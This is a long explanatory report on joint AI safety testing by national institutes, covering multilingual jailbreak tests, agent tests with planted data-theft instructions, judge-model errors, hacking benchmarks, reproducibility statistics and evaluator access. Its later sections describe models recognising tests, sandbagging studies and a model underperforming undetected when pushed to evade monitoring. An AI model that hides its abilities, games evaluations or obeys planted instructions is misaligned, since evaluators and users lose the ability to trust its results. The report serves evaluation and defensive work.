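Vij and colleagues report several limits. The published figures come from a single run per language, after repeat runs in a few languages had looked consistent. Most languages had few annotators, and Telugu and Farsi had one each. The Cantonese set had 148 prompts and the Farsi set 248, and neither contained the jailbreaks on which the models did worst, so their scores cannot be fairly compared with those of languages that had the full set. The testers also put the developer's instructions and the user's message into one block of text. Real products usually keep them apart, which may make jailbreaks harder than they were in these tests.

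The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by the UK. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark, which the Japanese and Korean institutes translated into their languages. The testers ran each item ten times and collected 800 samples on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published lessons about method but no success rates.

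### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

By July 2025 the members had moved from testing chat to testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. The testers assembled 156 tasks from public benchmarks and ten new fraud tasks from Kenya. They also wrote or adapted 132 simulated tools, such as functions for reading a file or searching a website, so that no agent could do real damage. The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into eight languages. For this round, they dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi.

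The criteria for passing depended on the type of task. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to steal data or send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if the planted instruction failed, unless it refused the user's own request. The remaining tasks were ordinary requests with a hidden risk. For example, an agent asked to publish a batch of posts, one of which contained a password, passed if it left the password out or asked what to do.

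The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. The closed model did best in English (57%), and the open-weight model did best in French (35%, compared with 24% in English). Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the languages across models and types of risk.

The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reports the 57% and 35% near a figure of about 99% from the languages exercise. The 99% was a peak for a narrow slice of the earlier results, so comparing these figures could mislead readers into concluding that AI had become far less safe in five months. The counterpart to the 99% is the 60 to 70% that agents reached on their best slices. The averages are a better match, at 46% and 23% for agents against 85.1% and 73.7% in the languages exercise.

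Even the averages measure different things, because the models, topics, scoring and most of the prompts had changed. In the languages exercise, a garbled answer could count as safe. In the agent exercise, a model failed if it bungled an ordinary request that contained a trap, and tasks that graders could not assess stayed in the total, which lowered the pass rate. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, partly because of faults in the tools. Some of the fall therefore reflects incompetence rather than unsafe behaviour.

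Some of it is probably real. The best evidence comes from the tasks in which a user openly asked for harm, because an agent could pass them only by refusing. According to the French team's analysis, Model A refused 56% of those fraud requests in English and 34% of the requests to leak information. Both rates are low for a closed commercial model, but they would be stronger evidence if the testers had also made the same requests in chat and compared the refusals.

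Canada's work on Farsi shows that an agent can also score better on safety because it is less capable. Both agents resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the team found from the logs that they were failing to operate the tools they needed to follow those instructions. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. This prediction is based on two models and 156 tasks, but the mechanism is plausible and could apply to any language that a model handles badly.

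The agents sometimes appeared to recognise that a task was a simulation. One agreed to create a fake identity and apply for an American social security number, then cautioned that people should use such simulations responsibly. The graders noticed at least two such cases in English for Model A and five for Model B. In other cases, the agents copied a planted instruction as ordinary text without treating it as a command, so they passed without much testing of their safeguards. Both problems are reasons to build more realistic tools.

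### Where judge models and people disagreed

Human grading is slow, so joint testing would be much faster if models could do the grading. In the languages exercise, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages. The rates were 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean.

The judge model and the human annotators disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the model listed practical steps and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge model accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse the act. The judge model also made plain errors. In a French test, a model told to keep the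 password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge model concluded that the secret had been kept.

A judge model can rarely disagree with human annotators and still have a serious weakness. Japan's team published full counts for 800 answers in four harm categories, not including jailbreaks. The judge model and the annotators disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 59 cases, or 7%. But the annotators found only 111 unacceptable answers, and the judge model missed 59 of them, more than half. It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted, which the team took as a sign of promise for screening. That seems generous, since a safety screen needs above all to catch bad answers. On these figures, a tester could trust the judge model's rejections but would have to recheck every answer it accepted.

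Judge models and human annotators disagreed more often on agents, where the grader has to follow a series of actions as well as a final answer. On average, one judge model differed from the annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. In the languages with the most disagreement, the rates reached 36% and 41%. In one task the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judge models classified the request as harmless. In others an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Annotators failed the agent for partial compliance, but some judge models passed it because the harm was incomplete. The judge models were usually more lenient than the annotators, although in Mandarin both were stricter.

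Part of that rise may come from a better procedure. In the languages exercise, the annotators could see the judge model's verdict while they worked, which may have biased them towards it. Japan's team criticised this, and for the agent exercise Singapore kept the verdicts off the main grading sheet.

Human graders were also inconsistent. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading, occasionally after seeing the judge model's verdict. A French and an English annotator disagreed on whether near-identical answers about disabling copyright protection were detailed enough to act on. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so inconsistent grading does not account for most of them.

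### Agents that hack

The UK led the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped with the analysis. The testers gave two open-weight models, E and F, the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. In each task, the agent has to find hidden text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The agents had ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

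The choice of benchmark affected success rates more than any other factor. Under the standard prompt in the test of prompt designs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. A claim that a model "can complete two-thirds of hacking tasks" therefore means almost nothing unless it names the tasks.

Most other changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although Model E had often hit the original limit. When the testers removed one of the agents' programming tools, the agents usually ran the same commands through another. This used far more tokens and somewhat lowered their success rate.

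The exception was temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the published account of its effect is inconsistent. In the statistical analysis, Model E got worse as temperature rose, while Model F was largely unaffected. The list of key findings in Seah and colleagues and the summary by UK AISI both give the reverse. The detailed results are almost certainly correct, so an official who read only the summary would have been misinformed about which model was affected.

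The test environment also had faults, so the success rates probably understate what the models could do. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automated scan of the logs also flagged missing internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Some tasks may have been hard only because the machine was offline, though the testers point out that better agents could have solved the affected tasks another way.

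### Who took part, and what came later

The US co-led the pilot, but its role in the exercises shrank quickly. Vij and colleagues list nine participants in the languages exercise, every member except the US, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also omits the US. The only sign of American involvement is in the cybersecurity part, where the International Network of AI Safety Institutes credits the US with input and analysis.

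The participant list for the agent exercise also omits the US. The testers used a version of Cybench that the American institute had written, and according to the Australian Department of Industry, the US sent a representative to the July 2025 meeting at which the Network published the results. The US thus went from running tests to supplying code in about eight months, and the published accounts do not explain why. A text that described the later results as the work of all ten members would be wrong, and it would overstate the results' political weight because many leading developers are American.

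The members have continued to test agents in smaller groups. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) reported a joint exercise with Korea's institute. The two institutes ran the same 12 everyday tasks, such as setting up a new employee, in separate test environments, and looked for five kinds of careless data handling. None of the tasks involved an attack on the agent. None of the three agents was both correct and safe throughout, and agents that finished a task had often looked at information they did not need. The study is small, but it covers the ordinary office use that most companies have in mind when they buy an agent.

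In a 2026 red-teaming challenge, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries looked for data leaks in AI applications in English and regional languages. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. The participants attacked finished applications instead of bare models, so their findings add a different kind of support to those of the languages exercise. The Network as a whole has meanwhile turned to written guidance, and AISI reported after the Seoul meeting that agents would be a particular focus of the next round.

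### Why the exercises do not rate products

The members stated that they were not judging any product. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a system is unsafe or ready for release. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the main focus of the agent exercise as "improving testing methods, not ranking models".

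This caution had technical as well as diplomatic reasons. The pilot had shown that one team's software could move a score by six points, and the members had set no threshold for judging a model by its score. They also tested mostly open-weight models, which any institute could run for itself, and published the later scores under anonymous labels, so drafters cannot trace those scores to a product and no developer has to answer for them.

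A product's safety could also differ greatly from that of the model inside it. In the agent exercise, the testers deliberately used a simple set-up with few guardrails so that they could see the model's own weaknesses, but a company might put a filter in front of the same model. Canada's team tried this on the Farsi prompts with a small filter model, which flagged every fraud prompt and 96.5% of the sensitive-information prompts as harmful. The sensitive-information set included harmless requests, so a company that used the filter this way might also turn away many honest customers.

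The lessons a drafter can safely take from the exercises are mostly about testing. The exercises support a recommendation to test safeguards separately in each language where people will use a system, and to have people check a judge model's work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the Network's members have already adopted a version of the point about languages. The exercises do not support ranking the languages, because the order changed with the model and the type of harm. There is also no good reason to put any of the percentages into a text written in late 2026, because the models date from mid-2025 or earlier and newer ones are much more capable.

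A government that wants a current figure for its own language can rerun the languages exercise, because Vij and colleagues published the prompts along with the Moonshot software. It would need native speakers to grade the answers, and some new prompts in case newer models have memorised the old ones.

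## Making results from different teams comparable

In the Network's pilot, three teams agreed on a maths score only after they had compared code and logs. Testers can often find out why their results differ if they know where to look and have kept the records. The example below uses invented figures to show what this involves.

Two national institutes, A and B, each put the same 400 prompts to the same model. Institute A records 88% safe answers and Institute B records 80%. The standard error of a score measures how far it would typically move if the team drew a different 400 prompts of the same kind. For a share p of n answers it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives √(0.88 × 0.12/400), or 1.6 points, for A and 2.0 points for B. The gap between the scores has a standard error of √(1.6² + 2.0²), or 2.6 points. The eight-point gap is about three times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that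 large about once in 500 comparisons. If anything, the formula exaggerates the role of chance, because it assumes that each institute drew its own prompts. These two used the same ones, so an unusually easy or hard set would tend to move both scores in the same direction.

The institutes almost certainly did something differently. The *Best Practice* that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 sets out the steps of an evaluation in order, and competent teams can diverge at every one. UK AISI's list of eight points that members had agreed on by February 2026 overlaps with much of it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models and found that a single choice by the tester could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

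### From the objective to the protocol

Both Network documents begin with the objective, the reason for running the test. Institute A may want to tell government departments whether they can buy the model for office work, while Institute B may want to know what a determined criminal could get out of it. A would use ordinary prompts and report an average, whereas B would rephrase each prompt until the model complied and report a result close to the worst case. In February the members agreed that the objective should determine whether evaluators test a model at its best or as people will use it. They left open whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm.

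Next the team has to decide what it is measuring, which evaluators call the construct. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy at answering maths problems. "Safe" is a much vaguer concept than mathematical reasoning. A model might agree to explain how to make a weapon and then give instructions that would fail. The graders for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, marked such answers as harmful because the model had shown it was willing to help. An institute concerned with actual damage could reasonably mark them safe.

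Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two safety rates are comparable only if they validly estimate the same underlying quantity. They point out that nobody would compare three-year survival on one medical treatment with two-year survival on another. Comparing red-teaming results raises a similar problem when one team tries each attack once and another counts an attack as successful if any of many attempts works. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds 1% of the time under the first rule and, with 50 attempts, about 40% of the time under the second. *CARE-MH* (2026), which compared benchmarks for mental-health chatbots, found that results were consistent where benchmarks shared a metric, and less so where the metrics had similar aims but different definitions.

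The team then chooses a test. The *Best Practice* tells evaluators to survey the public benchmarks, record what each is meant to measure, read some of the questions and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard. Two teams could follow this advice and still choose tests that disagree. Berriche and colleagues found that in four of their eight benchmarks over 95% of the questions tested recall of facts, while in a fifth over 95% tested analysis. They also compared very similar tasks from two benchmarks, and for two pairs of tasks the rankings of the same ten models had correlations of only 0.29 and 0.24, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two teams that name the same test may also have used different questions. One benchmark is reported to have 47,910 questions, but its makers released only 3,000, of which 661 are multiple-choice questions in English.

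Some officials would accept less comparability to get more useful results. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a draft method for organisations to build customised assessments instead of relying on what ANSI (2026), the American standards body, calls one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital would learn more from such an assessment than from a general benchmark, but a foreign ministry comparing hospitals in two countries would learn less.

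The protocol is the full set of procedures for running the test, including the prompt wording, model settings and scoring method. The most useful idea in the *Best Practice* is to treat producing answers and grading them separately. Graders should always use the same criteria. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The example has only one model, so it would be fair to require identical prompts and settings.

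Berriche and colleagues describe a seemingly harmless setting that distorted a model's score. One benchmark's software made each model stop writing at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, reasons before it answers, so it was cut off before it had answered anything, and the software recorded blanks. When the auditors let the model finish, its score rose by 85.9 points. Results can also differ between the companies that host a model, which may compress it or limit how much text it can read, so the *Best Practice* asks evaluators to record which provider they used. It also warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, where they should be least random.

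### Elicitation, scoring and reporting

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get a model to perform at the level that matters to the evaluator, which need not be its best. Differences in elicitation explain much of the gap between the British and American reading scores in the pilot. The *Best Practice* asks evaluators to log every change they try, with the reason and the effect. It also asks them to tune their prompts on different questions from those they report on, and calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the rest and reporting on the remaining 20–30%.

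The document does not calculate how much precision would be lost by following that advice. Roughly 100 of the 400 prompts would remain for the final score. The standard errors would double to 3.2 and 4.0 points, and the gap between A and B would have a standard error of about 5.2, so an 8-point difference would be compatible with chance. The document says that its percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more, so an institute that plans to tune its prompts should start with a much larger set. An institute that cannot obtain one may learn more by leaving its prompts untuned.

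Teams can diverge in many ways when scoring, including in how they treat unusable answers such as blanks or gibberish. Suppose the model gives 320 safe answers, 44 harmful ones and 36 garbled ones. A team that counts the garbled answers as failures reports 320/400, or 80%, while a team that excludes them reports 320/364, or 88%. This choice, which many published reports would not mention, could account for the whole gap between A and B.

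Judge models are a larger obstacle to comparison. *MUSE* (2026) had two OpenAI models grade the same 190 answers with the same instructions. The share of answers graded as complying with a harmful request was 12.1% with GPT-4o and 4.7% with GPT-5.2, a 7.4-point difference due to grading alone. When *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on one set of answers, their agreement was 0.232 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a single judge can give inconsistent results. In tests that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes, a judge model changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero.

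*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most negative finding, that judge models do barely better than chance when testers are attacking a model. The sample makes this look worse than it is, because people checked only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result is still relevant for an institute that reports how often attacks succeed, because the flagged answers are the ones it counts as successes. The *Best Practice* asks evaluators to validate a judge model against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests considering several judges.

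The final step is reporting the results. In February the members agreed that evaluators should state their methods and choices so that others can replicate the result, and should describe each evaluation separately, but they could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. Current practice falls well short of both goals. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Where outsiders and developers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders reported on average 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported none.

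Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so nobody can tell whether a second team would get the same scores. In 181 cases several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. That is a high rate, but the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and some of the benchmarks may be small enough for chance to produce a difference that large. Company reports often don't provide a second measurement either. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Only eight gave scores from rerunning the rival models under one set-up.

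### How much of the gap comes from scoring

If both institutes kept the model's answers, they can locate the source of their disagreement with little extra work. Suppose Institute A's graders mark Institute B's 400 answers and find 85% of them safe, where B's own graders found 80%. The answers are the same, so 5 of the 8 points between the institutes' results come from grading. The other 3 points are the gap between that 85% and the 88% that A's graders found for A's own answers. They may reflect how the institutes ran the model, but with a standard error of about 2.4 points they could easily be chance. As a check, B's graders can mark A's answers. If they find about 83% safe, B's graders are stricter by about 5 points on both sets. A very different figure would mean that the two groups of graders object to different things.

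Berriche and colleagues make the same distinction between regrading stored answers and generating new ones. Regrading isolates the effect of the grader because nothing else changes. A rerun with a different prompt gives a less certain result, because the model's randomness also affects it. This is a good reason to keep complete logs, including the judge model's, as the *Best Practice* recommends.

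Using one grader for both sets gives the institutes a common standard, though not necessarily the correct one. If Institute A's graders worked under its national law, the 5-point difference may reflect a real disagreement between two countries about what a model should be allowed to say, and a single grader would hide it.

The two scores also allow a rough estimate of how far apart other teams might land. Their standard deviation is 8/√2, or 5.7 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.8 points. Variances add, so the spread between teams is √(5.7² − 1.8²), or about 5.4 points. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only two teams. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.7 runs from 2.5 to 180 points, and the upper end is impossible for percentage scores. But if the true spread is near 5 points, money spent on more prompts would be mostly wasted, because 4,000 prompts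 each would cut the institutes' standard errors to about 0.5 and 0.6 points without reducing the spread between teams.

Now suppose that a non-binding text sets a threshold of at least 85% safe answers. The model passes in A's country and fails in B's. The drafters could require the whole 95% interval to lie above 85%. A's interval runs from 84.8% to 91.2%, so the model would fail in both countries, missing by 0.2 points in A's. They could also average the two scores, but the result, 84% with a standard error of 4 points, is too uncertain to show whether the model meets the threshold. A drafter who wants a number in the text would also have to specify the prompts, the grading guide, the treatment of unusable answers, and a rule for cases where two teams follow all of this and still disagree.

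### Repeatability, reproducibility and ring trials

Metrology, the science of measurement, has two terms for how closely results agree. Repeatability is how closely they agree when one team repeats a measurement with the same method and equipment over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different teams measure the same thing in different places with their own equipment. The spread across teams includes the spread within each team, so it is never smaller. In the example, if sampling error stands in for the variation within a team, the spread is 1.8 points within a team and 5.7 points across teams.

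AI researchers do not always use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" as laboratories do. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers to questions about bird flu, uses "repeatability" for rerunning the same prompt and "reproducibility" for rewording it. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.932 for repeatability and 0.962 for reproducibility. Under the laboratory definitions, reproducibility could not be the higher of the two. Drafters who use "reproducible" in an agreed text should say which meaning they intend.

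Some AI tests give different scores even when the same team repeats them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reran one test of AI agents 23 times without changing anything, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. One cause was that the judge model wrote new grading criteria for every task on every run. At that spread, two runs by one institute would differ by 8 points or more almost 30% of the time. Other tests are more repeatable. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found that the average scores from three identical runs differed by at most 0.4 points, although the score on an individual task typically moved by 5.9 points between runs. An institute therefore needs to measure the repeatability of each test it uses, and a norm that relied on single runs would be risky. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes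 an experiment in which the estimated effect of a change went from +23.3 to −9.3 points when the testers repeated it. They chose not to publish the numbers from their first test runs because readers tend to quote such figures as facts about the model.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself and matters to its users. A laboratory sample is supposed to stay the same between measurements, but a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In comments on NIST's draft guidance, researchers at Princeton argued that reliability should be an objective of evaluation alongside accuracy. Averaging over ten runs gives an institute a steadier score but hides how often a run went wrong, unless the institute reports that too.

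Laboratories measure reproducibility with a ring trial. An organiser sends portions of the same material, such as a blood sample, to many laboratories. Each measures its portion several times by the same written method without seeing the others' results. The organiser calculates how much results vary within and between laboratories, and investigates laboratories whose results are far from the rest. A laboratory that later uses the method alone can use this variation to put a realistic margin of error on a single result. Organisers usually want at least eight laboratories, for the same reason that two institutes are too few.

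The Network has enough members for a ring trial but has not published one on that scale. The pilot came closest, with three teams. A full trial could have two rounds. In one, every institute would grade the same stored answers, so that any difference came from grading. In the other, every institute would run the same prompts on the same model, and one panel would grade everything. An open-weight model would make a good sample because each institute could check that it had an identical file. A company-hosted model is harder to use because the company may change it during the trial.

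Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that divide the variation in scores among its sources and estimate how hard each question is. NIST illustrates them with 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) similarly separates the variation between languages in multilingual tests from the variation within each one. The same formulas could be used for institutes instead of languages with little change.

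### What the Network's document leaves out

The *Best Practice* covers existing automated tests built by others, mainly tests of capability. It excludes safeguard testing, including automated checks of whether a model refuses. It also excludes tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. The tests by Institutes A and B, with their 400 prompts and safe answers, would fall outside it, as would most of what the Network tested in its languages and agent exercises. Much of the advice on grading and logs still applies to these tests, but the document doesn't explain how to attack a model in a way that another institute could repeat.

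The gap matters most for agents, because the tester also has to choose the software that gives the model tools, handles errors and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on one programming benchmark with a standard set-up and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. The effect was smaller in *InfoOrgBench*, where changing the surrounding software moved average scores by less than one point, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. The first test covers programming and the second covers sorting information, so an evaluator cannot assume that either result holds for a third kind of task. The document says that its practices apply to many agent tests, and refers readers to guidance by NIST and others. According to AISI, Singapore's institute has written about how to test whole systems, including how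 to build realistic environments and how to judge both an agent's result and the way it got there.

The document also does not cover how to interpret results. It calls for evaluators to report standard errors or confidence intervals, but does not explain what a score implies about risk or how to combine scores from different tests. Keller and colleagues list both among the field's open problems, along with how well pre-release tests predict what happens after release. Interpretation is the part that drafters of norms need most, but ten governments would also find it the hardest to agree on, so its absence is understandable in a first document.

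### Problems that a shared protocol leaves in place

A ring trial measures agreement, and ten laboratories can agree on a wrong answer.

Test questions may have leaked into the model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question and has memorised the answers to 30% of a public test. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. Every institute that runs the test will get about 72%, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The *Best Practice* suggests keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026 NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers never see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping the data private makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions, so other countries would have to trust NIST's choice of questions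 or supply their own.

Saturated tests also make agreement between teams misleading. When every model scores about 97%, teams' results are close because there is little room to differ, and the standard error on 400 questions falls below one point. The few remaining errors may come from wrong official answers. Berriche and colleagues had an automatic checker examine 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and it judged the official answer wrong in 238 of them. That rate applies only to these suspicious questions, not to the whole benchmark, but such questions decide the ranking when scores are near the top of the scale.

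Models can also recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, so the researchers corrected for this bias in their method. Questions that drew out this ability in one model could fail on another, so they chose a separate set for each.

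These figures show that models can tell the difference when somebody asks. It is less clear whether they notice unprompted and then behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers added or removed a model's remarks about being tested and found at most small effects on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they thought they were not. The gap exceeded 1% in only five models. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour.

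A model that recognises a test may not behave as it normally would. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so. The *Best Practice* asks evaluators to report any such remarks and warns that their absence is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. Using identical prompts cannot solve the problem, because they give the model the same clues in every country. Institutes would do better to vary how realistic the prompts are and check whether the score changes.

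Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with because the model would be hiding the ability that the test is meant to measure. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that testers could not reliably distinguish honest models from ones their colleagues had trained to underperform. One idea comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25% right, so a score of 5% suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so the method did not work.

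There is little evidence so far that commercial models sandbag on their own initiative. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no instances. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The OpenAI result is little evidence of how often a model would do this unprompted, but it makes Anthropic's finding less reassuring because monitoring can miss cases. The safest course for an institute reporting a low capability score is to state how hard it tried to raise the score, and by what means, so that another team can try harder.

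## Who may see the models and the results

An institute can report how hard it tried to raise a model's score, but another team can try harder only if it has access to the model, and often it doesn't. Developers, public institutes and security agencies each hold something that a joint assessment needs, and each has reasons to withhold it.

| What assessors need | Who holds it | Why the holder keeps it back |
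|---|---|---|
| The model, including versions without safeguards | The developer | Theft of trade secrets or of the model itself, misuse by an evaluator, government orders |
| Internal documents, such as training-data summaries and the developer's own test reports | The developer | Competitors could copy methods, and attackers could find weak points |
| Test questions and answers | Public institutes and specialist test-makers | Dangerous content, and leaks into later models' training data |
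| The model's answers and the testers' logs | Whoever ran the test | They may contain working attacks or hazardous instructions |
| Threat information, such as who is planning attacks and which systems are vulnerable | Intelligence and security agencies | It exposes sources and weaknesses in national infrastructure |

Threat information gets the least attention, although any estimate of likelihood depends on it. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but only security agencies are likely to know how many attackers there are and what they could break into. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that estimating the threat from AI-assisted hacking may require detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure. Few governments would share that knowledge with an ally, and fewer would share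 it with a rival.

Developers and institutes also distrust each other. A developer does not want to give an institute its model, and the institute does not want to give the developer its test questions, because the developer might train its next model on them. Someone has to run the questions on the model, so one side must trust the other or both must trust a third party.

### What each level of access can show

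*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, meaning retrain it on chosen data. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal workings.

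An evaluator with only the public product can test whether it helps with dangerous requests while its filters are on, but not what the model could do for someone who gets past them. To test that, the evaluator needs the developer to switch the filters off and supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Both kinds of access still count as black-box. Seeing the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, also helps because it can show whether the model failed at a task or declined to do it.

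Grey-box access is most useful for rare behaviour. Suppose an evaluator asks for a dangerous recipe 300 times and the model refuses every time. By the usual rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of compliance is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, an attacker who asked 1,000 times would succeed about ten times. An evaluator who can see next-word probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to begin its answer with a particular compliant phrase, even if the chance is one in a million. The calculation covers only the phrases the evaluator thought of, so sampling is still necessary. Fine-tuning access lets evaluators test what a malicious customer could bring out by retraining the model. This matters most for open-weight models and for those whose developers sell retraining as a service.

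Evaluators want white-box access mainly to look for behaviour that a model hides, such as a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes what it does) or deliberate underperformance. The evidence that white-box methods can find such behaviour comes from open-weight models, and Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying them on a closed model. They also cite an auditing study by Taylor and colleagues in which testers could not reliably detect underperformance. White-box access probably improves an evaluator's chances of finding hidden behaviour, but evaluators could still miss it.

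Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with information and time to define three access levels. They tie the levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Level 1 gives black-box access and basic information, and might suit a minor update. Level 2 gives grey-box access and a detailed account of the developer's own evaluations, for a model much more capable than the last. Level 3 gives white-box access and full internal reports, for when the release decision depends on the outside result.

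Every level includes at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations according to the Code. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even the lowest level includes. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or rerun those that failed. However, a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model, in which case the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

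Developers can sometimes share a conclusion instead of a document. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Such an attestation puts almost no burden on the company, but METR had to accept the statement on trust.

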